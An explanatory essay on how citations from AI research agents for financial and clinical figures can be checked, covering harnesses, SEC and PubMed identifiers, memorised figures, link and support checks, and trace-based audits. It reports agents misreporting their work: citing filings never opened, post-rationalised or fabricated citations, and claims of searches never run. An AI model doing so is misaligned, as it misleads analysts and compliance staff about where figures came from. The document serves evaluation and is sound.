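# Citation requirements for AI research agents: verifying the sources of financial and clinical figures

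## Research agents, their sources and what a citation can show

An AI research agent is a language model that searches, opens documents, calculates and writes a cited answer over many steps, usually without anyone supervising each step. Typical jobs are pulling numbers out of company filings and collecting the results of clinical trials. Wrong numbers can do serious harm in both fields, so the people who set up these agents commonly give them a citation requirement, which is an instruction to name a source for every figure.

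A language model can sometimes give both a figure and its source without opening any document, because its training text includes company accounts, trial results and the names of the documents that report them. A citation alone therefore doesn't show that the model looked the figure up.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A program called the harness turns it into an agent. The harness gives the model a question and a list of tools. When the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or uses up its budget. The harness can also keep a trace, which is a log of the tool calls in one run and their results.

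In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) published a harness of this kind and used it to test models on 537 questions about US companies, 50 of which they made public. The harness has four tools: a Google search, a search of EDGAR (the public filings database of the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC), a parser that downloads a web page and stores its text, and a retrieval tool that passes stored text to the model. The instructions include today's date, because models otherwise guess it and are sometimes wrong. The model is also instructed to list its sources at the end. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) examined a later version of the agent with seven tools, including a calculator and a price history. The benchmark *FinFIRST* (2026) uses only web search, a page visitor and a Python interpreter.

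*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Gharzeddine and Saab, 2026) describes the EDGAR search tool. The agent supplies keywords and can also specify form types, company identifiers, a start date and an end date. For each matching filing, the tool returns the company's name, ticker and identifier, the form type, the filing date, a description and the document's web address, but no text from the filing itself. After one search, the agent therefore has enough information to write a credible-looking citation but may not have seen any figure to cite. Bigeard and colleagues describe Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, answering one question after calling both search tools but without properly retrieving anything from the results.

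A trace can show that an agent downloaded a quarterly report even if the model never received any of its text. In the version that Gharzeddine and Saab ran, the parser returns only a confirmation and the length of the stored text. The model receives the contents only when it calls the retrieval tool, and then as a summary. In the agent that Galeone and colleagues studied, a nested model call reads the stored filing and reports back, so a figure that reaches the main model may be another model's reading of the page. Anyone inspecting a trace therefore has to check what each call returned.

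*AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026), a set of 230 financial tasks, treats a claim as grounded if it is supported by tool outputs, retrieved text or calculations whose inputs appear in the trace. It excludes the model's own reasoning, plans and restatements, because repeating a number from earlier notes doesn't verify it. Calculations need to count because a correct figure might not appear in any filing. For example, companies don't file a quarterly report for their fourth quarter, so an agent may have to subtract the figure for the first nine months from the full-year figure, using two separate filings.

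A trace is evidence about one run only. Galeone and colleagues ran the same agent seven times on the same 18 questions without changing anything, and it met between 105 and 123 of 149 grading criteria. In six of the seven runs, it opened an Amazon filing for the wrong fiscal period. It made the same mistake with three other companies in some runs but not others. An auditor who has seen an agent use the right sources in earlier runs therefore still has little evidence about where a new figure came from.

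Clinical lookups also tend to go in stages. A keyword search of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical articles, returns a list of article numbers. A further call with one of those numbers returns the title, authors, journal, date and usually the abstract. The full article is elsewhere, sometimes behind a paywall, but abstracts often give a trial's main result, so an agent may have retrieved a figure without opening the paper. A lookup on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, returns a trial's sponsor, design, enrolment, planned outcomes and status. It returns results only if the sponsor has posted them, so an agent can find the right record and still have no result to quote.

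### The sources and their identifiers

Most of the financial documents in the table are SEC forms, which the SEC's *Using EDGAR to Research Investments* describes for investors. The last column gives the identifier, if there is one, that a program can use to find the particular document or record.

| Source | What it contains | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10-K | A company's annual report, with audited financial statements | Accession number |
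| 10-Q | Its quarterly report, with unaudited statements | Accession number |
| 8-K | News of a material event between periodic reports | Accession number |
| Proxy statement (DEF 14A) | Executive pay, large shareholdings, matters for a shareholder vote | Accession number |
| Form 13F | The quarterly holdings of an investment manager | Accession number |
| Earnings release | A company's announcement of its results | That of the 8-K, if the company attached the release to one |
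| Trial name | A short label, often an acronym | None |
| Registry record | A trial's design and status, sometimes its results | NCT number |
| Journal article | A published report of a trial | PMID (PubMed's article number), usually also a DOI |
| Company press release about a trial | The sponsor's own announcement | None, unless the company attached it to an 8-K |

EDGAR assigns an accession number to every submission it accepts. The SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data* gives the example 0001193125-15-118890, in which the first ten digits identify the submitter, 15 is the year, and the remaining digits are a running count. The submitter may be the company or an outside filing agent, so the first ten digits may not match the company's identifier. The format is simple enough that a model could easily produce a plausible number that belongs to no filing, so a program has to look up the number instead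 of only checking its format.

The SEC makes it fairly easy to check that a filing exists. Its data service, documented in *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, returns a company's filing history on request, so a program can confirm that the company filed a 10-Q on a given date. But an accession number identifies a whole filing, which may contain hundreds of figures, rather than the specific figure cited. SEC staff also sometimes remove a filing at the filer's request, for instance because it was a duplicate, so an accession number that leads to no filing isn't quite proof that the number was invented.

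Earnings releases are harder to cite. The SEC requires most 8-K disclosures within four business days of the event, and an earnings release attached to an 8-K can share the filing's accession number. The copy on the company's website has only a web address, which the company can change. The release's figures may also differ from those in the later report. Trial names are even less reliable for identifying a source, because different research groups have used the same acronym for unrelated trials, and a single large trial can produce many articles. A careful citation gives the NCT number for the trial and the PMID for the article that reported the figure.

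The list of forms may change. In May 2026 the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S in place of 10-Qs. It was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) appeared. If a company chose the 10-S, there would be no new 10-Q to support a quarterly revenue figure.

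### Answering from memory

Answering from memory means stating something the model learned in training instead of something it read during the run. Knowledge learned in training is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output.

Language models recall some companies' revenue far better than others'. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models for the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies between 1980 and 2022, a total of about 197,000 questions, without letting them look anything up. They counted an answer as a success if it was within 10% of the real figure. For four models from 2024, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of success by 2.5 to 3.6. Recent years were also easier. Llama 3 70B succeeded for 54% of companies when asked about 2017 and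 6% when asked about 1995.

The likely reason is that newspapers, analysts and websites repeat a giant company's revenue thousands of times, while a small company's revenue may appear in little besides its own filing. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) cites earlier work by Mallen and colleagues that found the same split between popular and rare subjects generally. Famous trials should show this pattern too, since reviews, guidelines and conference reports repeat their headline results, but this is an inference because Shah and colleagues tested only revenue.

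Remembered figures still aren't safe to rely on when a company is well known. The same increase in market value also multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by between 1.1 and 1.8. Right and wrong figures could both become more common because the models declined to give a number less often. The experiment's 10% margin is also generous, since it accepts revenue that is 8% off, which would be an error in an analyst's report.

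Test designers have tried to stop models from answering from memory. Bigeard and colleagues had experts focus on documents published in 2024 or later, after most models of the time had finished training. This protection weakens over time because newer models may well have learned from those documents.

### Four questions about a cited figure

When an agent gives a figure and a source, a sceptical reader could be asking any of these:

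1. Existence: is there such a document?
2. Support: does the document give this figure, for the company, period or trial in the claim?
3. Retrieval: did the agent obtain the figure during this run?
4. Dependence: did the answer come from the cited source, so that a different number there would have changed it?

Anyone with the finished answer can look up a cited source to check that it exists and read it to check that it supports the figure. Checking what the agent retrieved requires its trace, which most readers never see. Calling a figure "retrieved" is also ambiguous, because an agent can retrieve it from one document and cite another that it never opened.

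Dependence is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what the model would have answered if the source had been different. To test it, Abbas and colleagues take a value that appears both in a model's answer and in the passages it received, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask again. If the model now gives the false value, it was using the passages; if it repeats the original, it was answering from memory. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced it. A citation that is correct but not faithful is post-rationalised, a term they take from Wallat and colleagues. Checking that a passage supports the claim can't detect this, because a model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees.

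Whether the figure is true is a separate question. If a tool returns a wrong number and the agent repeats it, *AgenticFinBench* classes the claim as grounded, because the error came from the source. A figure the agent remembers can also be accurate, and the benchmark classes a claim as "verified but ungrounded" if outside evidence confirms it but the trace doesn't support it.

### An invented example

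Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a note on a drug company. The note gives quarterly revenue of $412 million and cites the latest 10-Q by accession number. It also gives a hazard ratio of 0.71 from a heart-failure trial called TAMARACK-2 and cites a journal article by PMID. The company, the trial and both figures are invented for this example.

A hazard is the rate at which an event, such as death or admission to hospital, occurs at a given moment among patients who haven't yet had it. The hazard ratio divides the hazard in the treated group by the hazard in the control group. If the ratio stays constant over time, 0.71 means that treated patients have the event at a rate 29% lower throughout. It does not mean that 29% fewer of them ever have it. The share still free of the event in the treated group equals the control group's share raised to the power of the hazard ratio:

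$$S_{\text{treated}}(t) = S_{\text{control}}(t)^{0.71}$$

If 60% of control patients are event-free after three years, the figure for treated patients is 0.60 to the power 0.71, or about 70%. So roughly 30% of treated patients have had the event, compared with 40% of controls, a reduction of about a quarter.

The note would look much the same however the agent got its two numbers. Here are some of the ways it might have done so.

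| What happened | Source exists | Source supports figure | Agent retrieved figure | Answer depended on cited source | Figure is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $412 million: the agent opened the 10-Q and copied the figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $412 million: it opened the 10-Q but would have written 412 whatever the filing contained | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| $412 million: it found the figure in a news story and cited the 10-Q unopened | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the story | No | Yes |
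| $412 million: it copied the figure from the 10-Q, which contained an accounting error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.71: it remembered both the result and the correct PMID | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 0.71: it remembered the result but gave the PMID of an unrelated article | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 0.71: it remembered the result and made up a PMID that leads nowhere | No | No | No | No | Yes |
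| 0.71: it gave the correct PMID, but the article reports 0.79 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A reader who followed the citations would catch the unrelated article, the dead PMID and the misremembered result. But a reader who finds the dead PMID will probably conclude that the agent also made up the hazard ratio, when 0.71 was correct. The trace would reveal the news story and show that the agent never looked up TAMARACK-2. It would not show whether the agent copied the revenue figure or would have written it anyway, since the agent opened the same filing in both cases.

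People disagree about whether a citation is adequate when an agent recalls a hazard ratio from memory and attaches the correct PMID. The link works, the article reports 0.71, and the number is correct. That is enough for an analyst who wants a reliable figure, but a compliance officer who has to record where the agent got it has no source to enter.

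## The view that a citation is good when its source exists and supports the claim

On the simplest view, a citation is good if its source exists and supports the claim, regardless of how the writer arrived at the claim. If an analyst writes that quarterly revenue was $412 million and cites the 10-Q, a colleague can open the filing and check. The colleague can do this whether the analyst read the filing this morning or remembered the number from last month. Academic journals treat human authors this way, since a referee may look up a reference but won't ask when the author last read it.

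The best argument for this view is that outsiders can check the citation themselves. Company filings are public and libraries can get most journal articles, so readers don't have to trust the agent or its operator, and they can repeat the check years later, when the agent's trace may be gone. Most readers also want to know whether the figure is right, and if the source gives a different one, the answer is wrong, however carefully the agent searched.

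*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarises how researchers first turned this view into a test for language models. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues defined a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which requires that a reader can verify generated text against an independent document. Bernd Bohnet and colleagues applied AIS to question answering and found that correct answers were often badly attributed and vice versa, with a correlation of only 0.45 between correctness and attribution. In 2023 Tianyu Gao and colleagues released ALCE, the first benchmark to score the citations that models place in their own answers. On one of its question sets, even the best models available then lacked complete support for their statements half the time.

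### Checking that a source exists

A program checks a web address by requesting the page and reading the status code that the server returns. Code 200 means the server delivered a page, 404 means it found none, and 403 means it refused access, often because the site blocks automated visitors. Rao and colleagues call an address non-resolving if the request fails or returns an error other than 403.

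An address that doesn't resolve may once have worked, so the program next looks it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page existed and the link is stale. If there is no copy, Rao and colleagues class the address as hallucinated, meaning that the model probably invented it. The distinction matters because a reader may still find the evidence in the archived copy of a stale page.

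The archive has gaps, so Rao and colleagues' method counts a real page as hallucinated if it has gone offline and was never archived. This pushes their hallucination rates up. They describe the rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out blocked pages, but it seems safer to treat them as estimates that could be too high or too low.

Checking an identifier such as a PMID means looking up the number and comparing the record's title, authors and year with those in the citation. This comparison is needed because an invented citation can carry a number that belongs to something else. *CiteAnchor* (2026) gives the example of a made-up survey of language models whose preprint number leads to an unrelated paper about web search. Several web pages repeat the made-up reference, so a checker that relies on a search engine finds it and concludes that the survey exists.

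*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* applied this kind of comparison to citations the chatbot gave for orthopaedic guidelines. Only 49.34% fully matched the PubMed record. Some mismatches were trivial, since a typing error counted the same as a wrong author.

Programs that check whole reference lists are less reliable than this procedure might suggest. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five on documents known to contain invented references. The programs gave useful warnings, but they sometimes misread the reference, and their databases had incomplete records or lacked the work altogether. Company filings are easier to check because EDGAR has nearly all of them.

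### How often cited addresses fail

Rao and colleagues ran their address check on ten systems' answers to the 100 research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Two of the systems were deep research agents, which write long reports, and eight were search-augmented models, which have built-in web search and answer after a single query. Between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses didn't resolve, and 3% to 13% neither resolved nor had an archived copy. The table shows seven of the ten systems.

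| System | Addresses checked | Non-resolving | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

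Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors compound over many steps of searching and writing. But there were only two agents, and Gemini's supplied almost three-quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than the average search-augmented model. The combined rate therefore reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research agents in general.

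None of the dead addresses from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their two smaller versions had an archived copy. A system that takes its links from a search index will sometimes return a page that has since gone offline, so Rao and colleagues took the absence of such links as a sign that these models were generating addresses themselves. They couldn't confirm this without access to the companies' search systems, and they had only about 300 to 400 addresses for each model.

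A second test gave 2,177 expert-written questions from 32 fields to three newer models with web search: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of the web addresses Claude cited didn't resolve, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini. Business had the lowest failure rate of any field, at 5.4% across the three models.

The medical figures include stale links, so they are not rates of invention. Rao and colleagues took the addresses in this test from the records of each company's search tool instead of from the answers, so many of the dead ones may be old search results that the models never showed to a reader. All the models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

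### Letting the agent check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that runs the address check and returns one of four labels: live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They gave the same three models this tool and had them answer 435 of the expert questions. The models could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again.

| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after |
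|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The loop failed with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, which called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were dead, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. An operator who installs such a checker therefore needs to test whether the model acts on the results. A stricter harness could delete any link that fails.

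Between 10% and 20% of the addresses came back as unknown, mostly because sites blocked the program or limited its requests. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown addresses from the earlier test in a real browser and found that 89% belonged to working pages or to working sites that restricted access. So an unknown result shouldn't count as an invented source. This matters especially for clinical figures, because many of the blocked pages belong to large academic publishers.

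The experiment measured only whether links worked, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with any live page, even one that didn't contain the figure.

### Published documents with invented sources

In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain. *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references. Most of the commentary's more than ten references don't appear in any public database. Looking up each number in PubMed would have given the authors the correct references and exposed the invented ones before they submitted the commentary.

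Invented references appear well beyond one commentary. 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), interviewed Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a screening of almost 2.5 million biomedical papers that The Lancet published in May 2026. Invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. In one cancer journal article from 2025, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were invented. At the time of the screening, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

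Topaz attributes the rise partly to chatbots and partly to companies that sell ready-made papers and journals that don't check references. Topaz started the project after a chatbot added a false reference to a commentary that Topaz was polishing. Topaz had checked all the references and missed it, but a journal editor noticed. The trend may have reversed since then. The headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) on 28 November suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

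The same problem appeared in finance in June 2026, when Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a report by the accounting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. KPMG's report was about AI, not any company's accounts.

Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) covers a ruling against the US Department of Health and Human Services over its calls for grant applications. According to the headline, the department had cited fake studies and wilfully misinterpreted others. Checking whether each study existed would have caught the fakes, but someone would have had to read the real studies to find the misinterpretations.

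### Checking that a source supports the claim

To check support, a program splits the answer into claims and notes which sources each one cites, then fetches those sources and extracts their text. A judge then decides whether the text entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. The judge used to be a small model trained for this task, but is now usually a large language model with written instructions.

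The usual scores are citation recall and citation precision. *Wyvern* (2026), a system for writing illustrated reports, sets them out in the form that Gao and colleagues and others had used. Let $f(c, R)$ be 1 if the sources in the set $R$, read together, support the claim $c$, and 0 if they don't. For $N$ claims, each with its own set of cited sources,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(c_i, R_i)$$

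Precision is the share of citations that help support their claims. A citation counts if the sources cited for the claim together support it, and either that source supports the claim alone or the other sources can't support it on their own.

Here are four claims that the invented note on the drug company might make, with six citations between them.

| Claim | Cited sources | Supported? | Citations that count |
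|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last quarter was $412 million | Latest 10-Q | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Revenue in the final quarter of last year was $398 million | Last year's 10-K and third-quarter 10-Q | Yes, by subtraction | 2 of 2 |
| The hazard ratio in TAMARACK-2 was 0.71 | Journal article and the company's home page | Yes, by the article alone | 1 of 2 |
| 12% of treated patients had a serious side effect | Registry record with no posted results | No | 0 of 1 |

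Three of the four claims have support, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%.

Some checkers judge each source separately. They would wrongly fail both citations for the second claim, because neither filing is enough alone, and only two of the six citations would pass. Anyone comparing agents on financial figures should therefore first find out whether the checker can assess two filings together.

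How much of the source the judge sees also matters. In the citation test of *InsightRAG* (2026), which generates surveys of academic literature, the judge usually gets a title, address or similar details instead of the full paper. Those details may show that an article is about TAMARACK-2, but not that it reports 0.71.

*CompareDR* (2026) gives its judge instructions that are more suitable for figures. The judge can return a verdict of partial support, for example when a source confirms only one part of a claim. If the program couldn't fetch the document, the judge must not treat that as a contradiction. The judge also gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does, so an agent gets no credit for a bad citation when another document confirms the figure.

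### How often cited sources support the claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a checker called SourceCheckup. The researchers put 800 common medical questions to seven models and judged about 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Independent assessments by doctors backed up these results.

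Those models are old now, but a newer one had similar trouble with a different task. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on a 2024 exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. It scored at least as well as senior trainees, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented their source, including some attached to correct answers. A reader who trusted the references because the answers were right would often have been misled.

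In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) audited nine public search and research systems in August 2025, using 303 questions. For each answer, they checked every statement against every source, recording whether the statement cites the source and whether the source supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. In their worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so it scores 57%.

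The second grid also shows supporting evidence that the answer didn't cite. In the example, there are ten places where a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its citation thoroughness is 4/10. This separates two faults that look alike to a reader. Either no listed source supports the statement, or one does but the citation points to another. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the second fault in more recent chatbots, which based some of their claims on search results they didn't cite.

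GPT-5's deep research mode had the best citation accuracy in the audit, at 79.1%, and its sources did not support 12.5% of its relevant statements. For Perplexity's research mode, the unsupported share was far higher, at 97.5%, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. Those two numbers are hard to reconcile, since a citation is accurate only if the source supports the statement. The 97.5% figure should therefore be treated with some caution.

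This audit used a language model as the judge. When Venkit and colleagues compared its judgments with people's on 100 support checks, the correlation was 0.62. If about half the statements had support, the model and the people would have disagreed on roughly one check in five, so small differences between systems mean little. The program also couldn't read about 15% of the web pages, and the audit left those out of the support scores.

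### More searching, less support

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The team, from the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 130 research questions. For all eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. Support for the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

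A reader who clicks a few links and glances at the pages will nearly always be reassured, often wrongly. In the clearest case, GPT-5.4, 100.0% of the links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% of the citations supported the facts.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. Support for the cited claims fell as the models searched more.

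| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22, an average of 42. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% at every setting. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with more pages in its context is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

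That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. An agent limited to two searches will probably write a short answer with a few easy facts, while one that searches 150 times may attempt harder claims. Its claims may also draw on several pages, but the test compares each claim with only one page at a time. A citation at the end of a passage also counts for all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation for a longer passage has more chances to fail. To isolate the effect of overload, a test would have to keep the claims the same and vary only how much the agent reads.

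The scores also combine several faults. A citation fails the fact check if the page contradicts the claim, if it doesn't mention the fact, or if the judge is unsure. An analyst would treat these differently. If a 10-Q gives another revenue figure, the note is probably wrong, but if the page doesn't mention revenue, someone just has to find a better source. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model had read the source before answering.

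### People as checkers

Automated judges make mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to use experts instead. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well PhD-level specialists verify claims from AI research reports. The reports addressed questions that the specialists had set themselves, in fields where they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Some of these were true claims with clear citations, and the others were real sentences in which the researchers had planted errors, such as a citation to the wrong paper, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification.

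Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. They knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The specialists' result is worse than it looks. Four out of five hidden tests contained errors, so rejecting every claim unread would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have let many false claims through. Ordinary reports contain fewer errors, since 27% of the benchmark's other test claims lacked support. People who accept claims too readily would therefore score better on a normal report, but they would still miss many of the errors that a check is supposed to find.

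The specialists also had to judge each claim against the scientific literature as a whole, which is a much broader task than looking up a number. Huang and colleagues set this task because they think checking only the cited source is too weak, since the source may be out of date or the agent may have picked it for convenience. Finding $412 million in a named 10-Q is far easier, and people would surely get it right more than 60.8% of the time. The result applies more directly to a claim such as "the drug reduces heart-failure admissions", for which a reviewer has to weigh several trials.

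In three further rounds, AI agents checked the same claims and gave their verdicts with reasons, and the specialists decided whether to change their own. The specialists' accuracy rose substantially, to 90.9%, and they didn't just defer to the agents. In an analysis of how verdicts changed, specialists corrected their own mistake after seeing a correct agent on 22.4% of the hidden tests. A wrong agent misled them on 2.8%, and they kept the right answer despite a wrong agent on another 13.3%.

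This suggests giving a human reviewer the claim, the relevant passage and a reasoned verdict instead of just a link. Checking would still take a long time. Building the benchmark took over 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. Even at five minutes per figure, a reviewer would need almost 17 hours for a report with 200 figures. Huang and colleagues had their specialists check only 40 claims per report, choosing those that mattered most and were most likely to be wrong.

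## The view that a figure must appear in the record of what the agent retrieved

On a stricter view of citation, an agent may report a figure only if its trace contains the figure or the numbers from which the agent calculated it. This is because a compliance officer who has to record where the note's $412 million came from can confirm the number in the 10-Q, but needs the trace to see how the agent got it.

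The best argument for this rule is that it can expose an agent's habit of writing figures from memory before that habit produces a wrong number. Such an agent will often be right about Apple's revenue and may well be wrong about a small manufacturer's, yet the two notes will look equally well sourced. An operator who checks the Apple figure against the filing may find nothing wrong, but the trace would show that the agent hadn't looked anything up.

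Most errors by finance agents also seem to come from sourcing. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 190 runs from a public dataset in which an agent answered a financial question incorrectly. In 145 of them (76%), the evidence was missing, wrong or didn't support the answer, while two involved faulty arithmetic. One agent queried the wrong income table for Walmart and reported that the company's foreign income had fallen by 8.9%, when it had grown by 65.6%. The trace records the query, so an auditor can find the mistake without redoing the research. A language model categorized the runs and nobody checked its labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between 145 and two is large.

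A trace can also preserve the text as the agent received it. A source checker has to fetch the page again and may find a paywall or a newer version, which matters for earnings releases on company websites. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, took the documents from their systems' logs for this reason. *Mint-Agent* (2026) describes a family of finance models whose harness keeps such a record, an evidence ledger, so that the agent can "recover the evidence it relied on".

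### How a log check works

Suppose the note also says that revenue in the final quarter of last year was $398 million, citing last year's 10-K and third-quarter 10-Q. The trace shows that the agent received $1,570 million for the full year from the 10-K and $1,172 million for the first nine months from the 10-Q. A log check would go like this:

1. Extract the claim, with its company, measure, period and unit.
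2. Search the tool outputs for $398 million or, failing that, for numbers that could produce it.
3. Repeat the calculation: 1,570 − 1,172 = 398.
4. Check that the filings in which the search found the numbers are the ones the note cites.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that skipped the extraction step and withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool output. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 62 answers for this reason. Without the monitor, the same model had got 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, so the monitor did worse than withholding answers at random. This was partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as figures to check. The extraction rules in *AgenticFinBench* avoid this by requiring each numerical claim to name a company or other subject, a measure and a value,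 along with any unit, currency and period that the answer gives.

For the search, Guan and colleagues have a language model copy out the passage that supports each number. An ordinary program then checks that the passage appears word for word in the evidence and contains the number. If either check fails, the program discards the quotation, so the model can't support a number with an invented quotation. The model can still label a genuine quotation with the wrong period or unit.

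The search also has to cover the whole trace. *AgenticFinBench* notes in its audit instructions that a tool call's entry may be empty because the harness stored the result in a later message to the model. A checker that looked only at the entry would wrongly conclude that the tool had returned nothing. The instructions also exclude descriptions of what a tool can do, since these aren't results.

Repeating the arithmetic is the easiest step to automate, but it finds few errors. It would catch one that Guan and colleagues describe, in which an agent added −27 and 21 to get −6, then reported that Citibank's pension expense would increase by $6 million. But if an agent subtracts the wrong year's figures, a program that repeats the subtraction will get the same wrong answer.

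Guan and colleagues' checker abstains when the evidence is insufficient. On claims from the finance dataset, 76.7% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 56.4% of those that a language model accepted when asked to judge them directly. A log check alone can't explain the whole difference, because the checker also tests definitions and accounting rules, and it abstained more often than the language model.

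Language models can check claims against the log about as consistently as people. In *AgenticFinBench*, the auditor judged whether the log supported each of 2,126 claims, and it agreed with the experts' final verdict 92.3% of the time. Two experts working separately agreed with each other 93.1% of the time. At the auditor's rate, a report with 200 figures would get about 15 verdicts that experts would reject.

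### Fabrication and misattribution

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, use a log check to separate two faults that can look the same in a source check. They compare each claim in a report with the documents it cites. If those don't support it, they search everything else the agent retrieved. They call the fault misattribution if another retrieved document supports the claim, and fabrication if none does.

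| Research agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |

Distinguishing misattributed figures from fabricated ones is useful because they need different repairs. An editor can fix a misattributed figure by citing the right document, which is already in the trace, but has to find evidence for a fabricated one or delete the claim. The word "fabricated" is harsher than the test justifies, though, because it also covers correct figures that the model remembered.

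These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary work. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 questions because two other agents had done badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. The agents' makers generally didn't provide affordable access to structured logs, so the researchers rebuilt the traces from the steps shown on each product's web page. If an agent read a document that the page didn't display, a claim that relied on that document would have counted as fabricated.

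### Receipts for tool calls

A model can write "I searched EDGAR and found revenue of $412 million" without searching anything. The harness runs the tools, so it can record each call and issue a receipt that the model can't forge.

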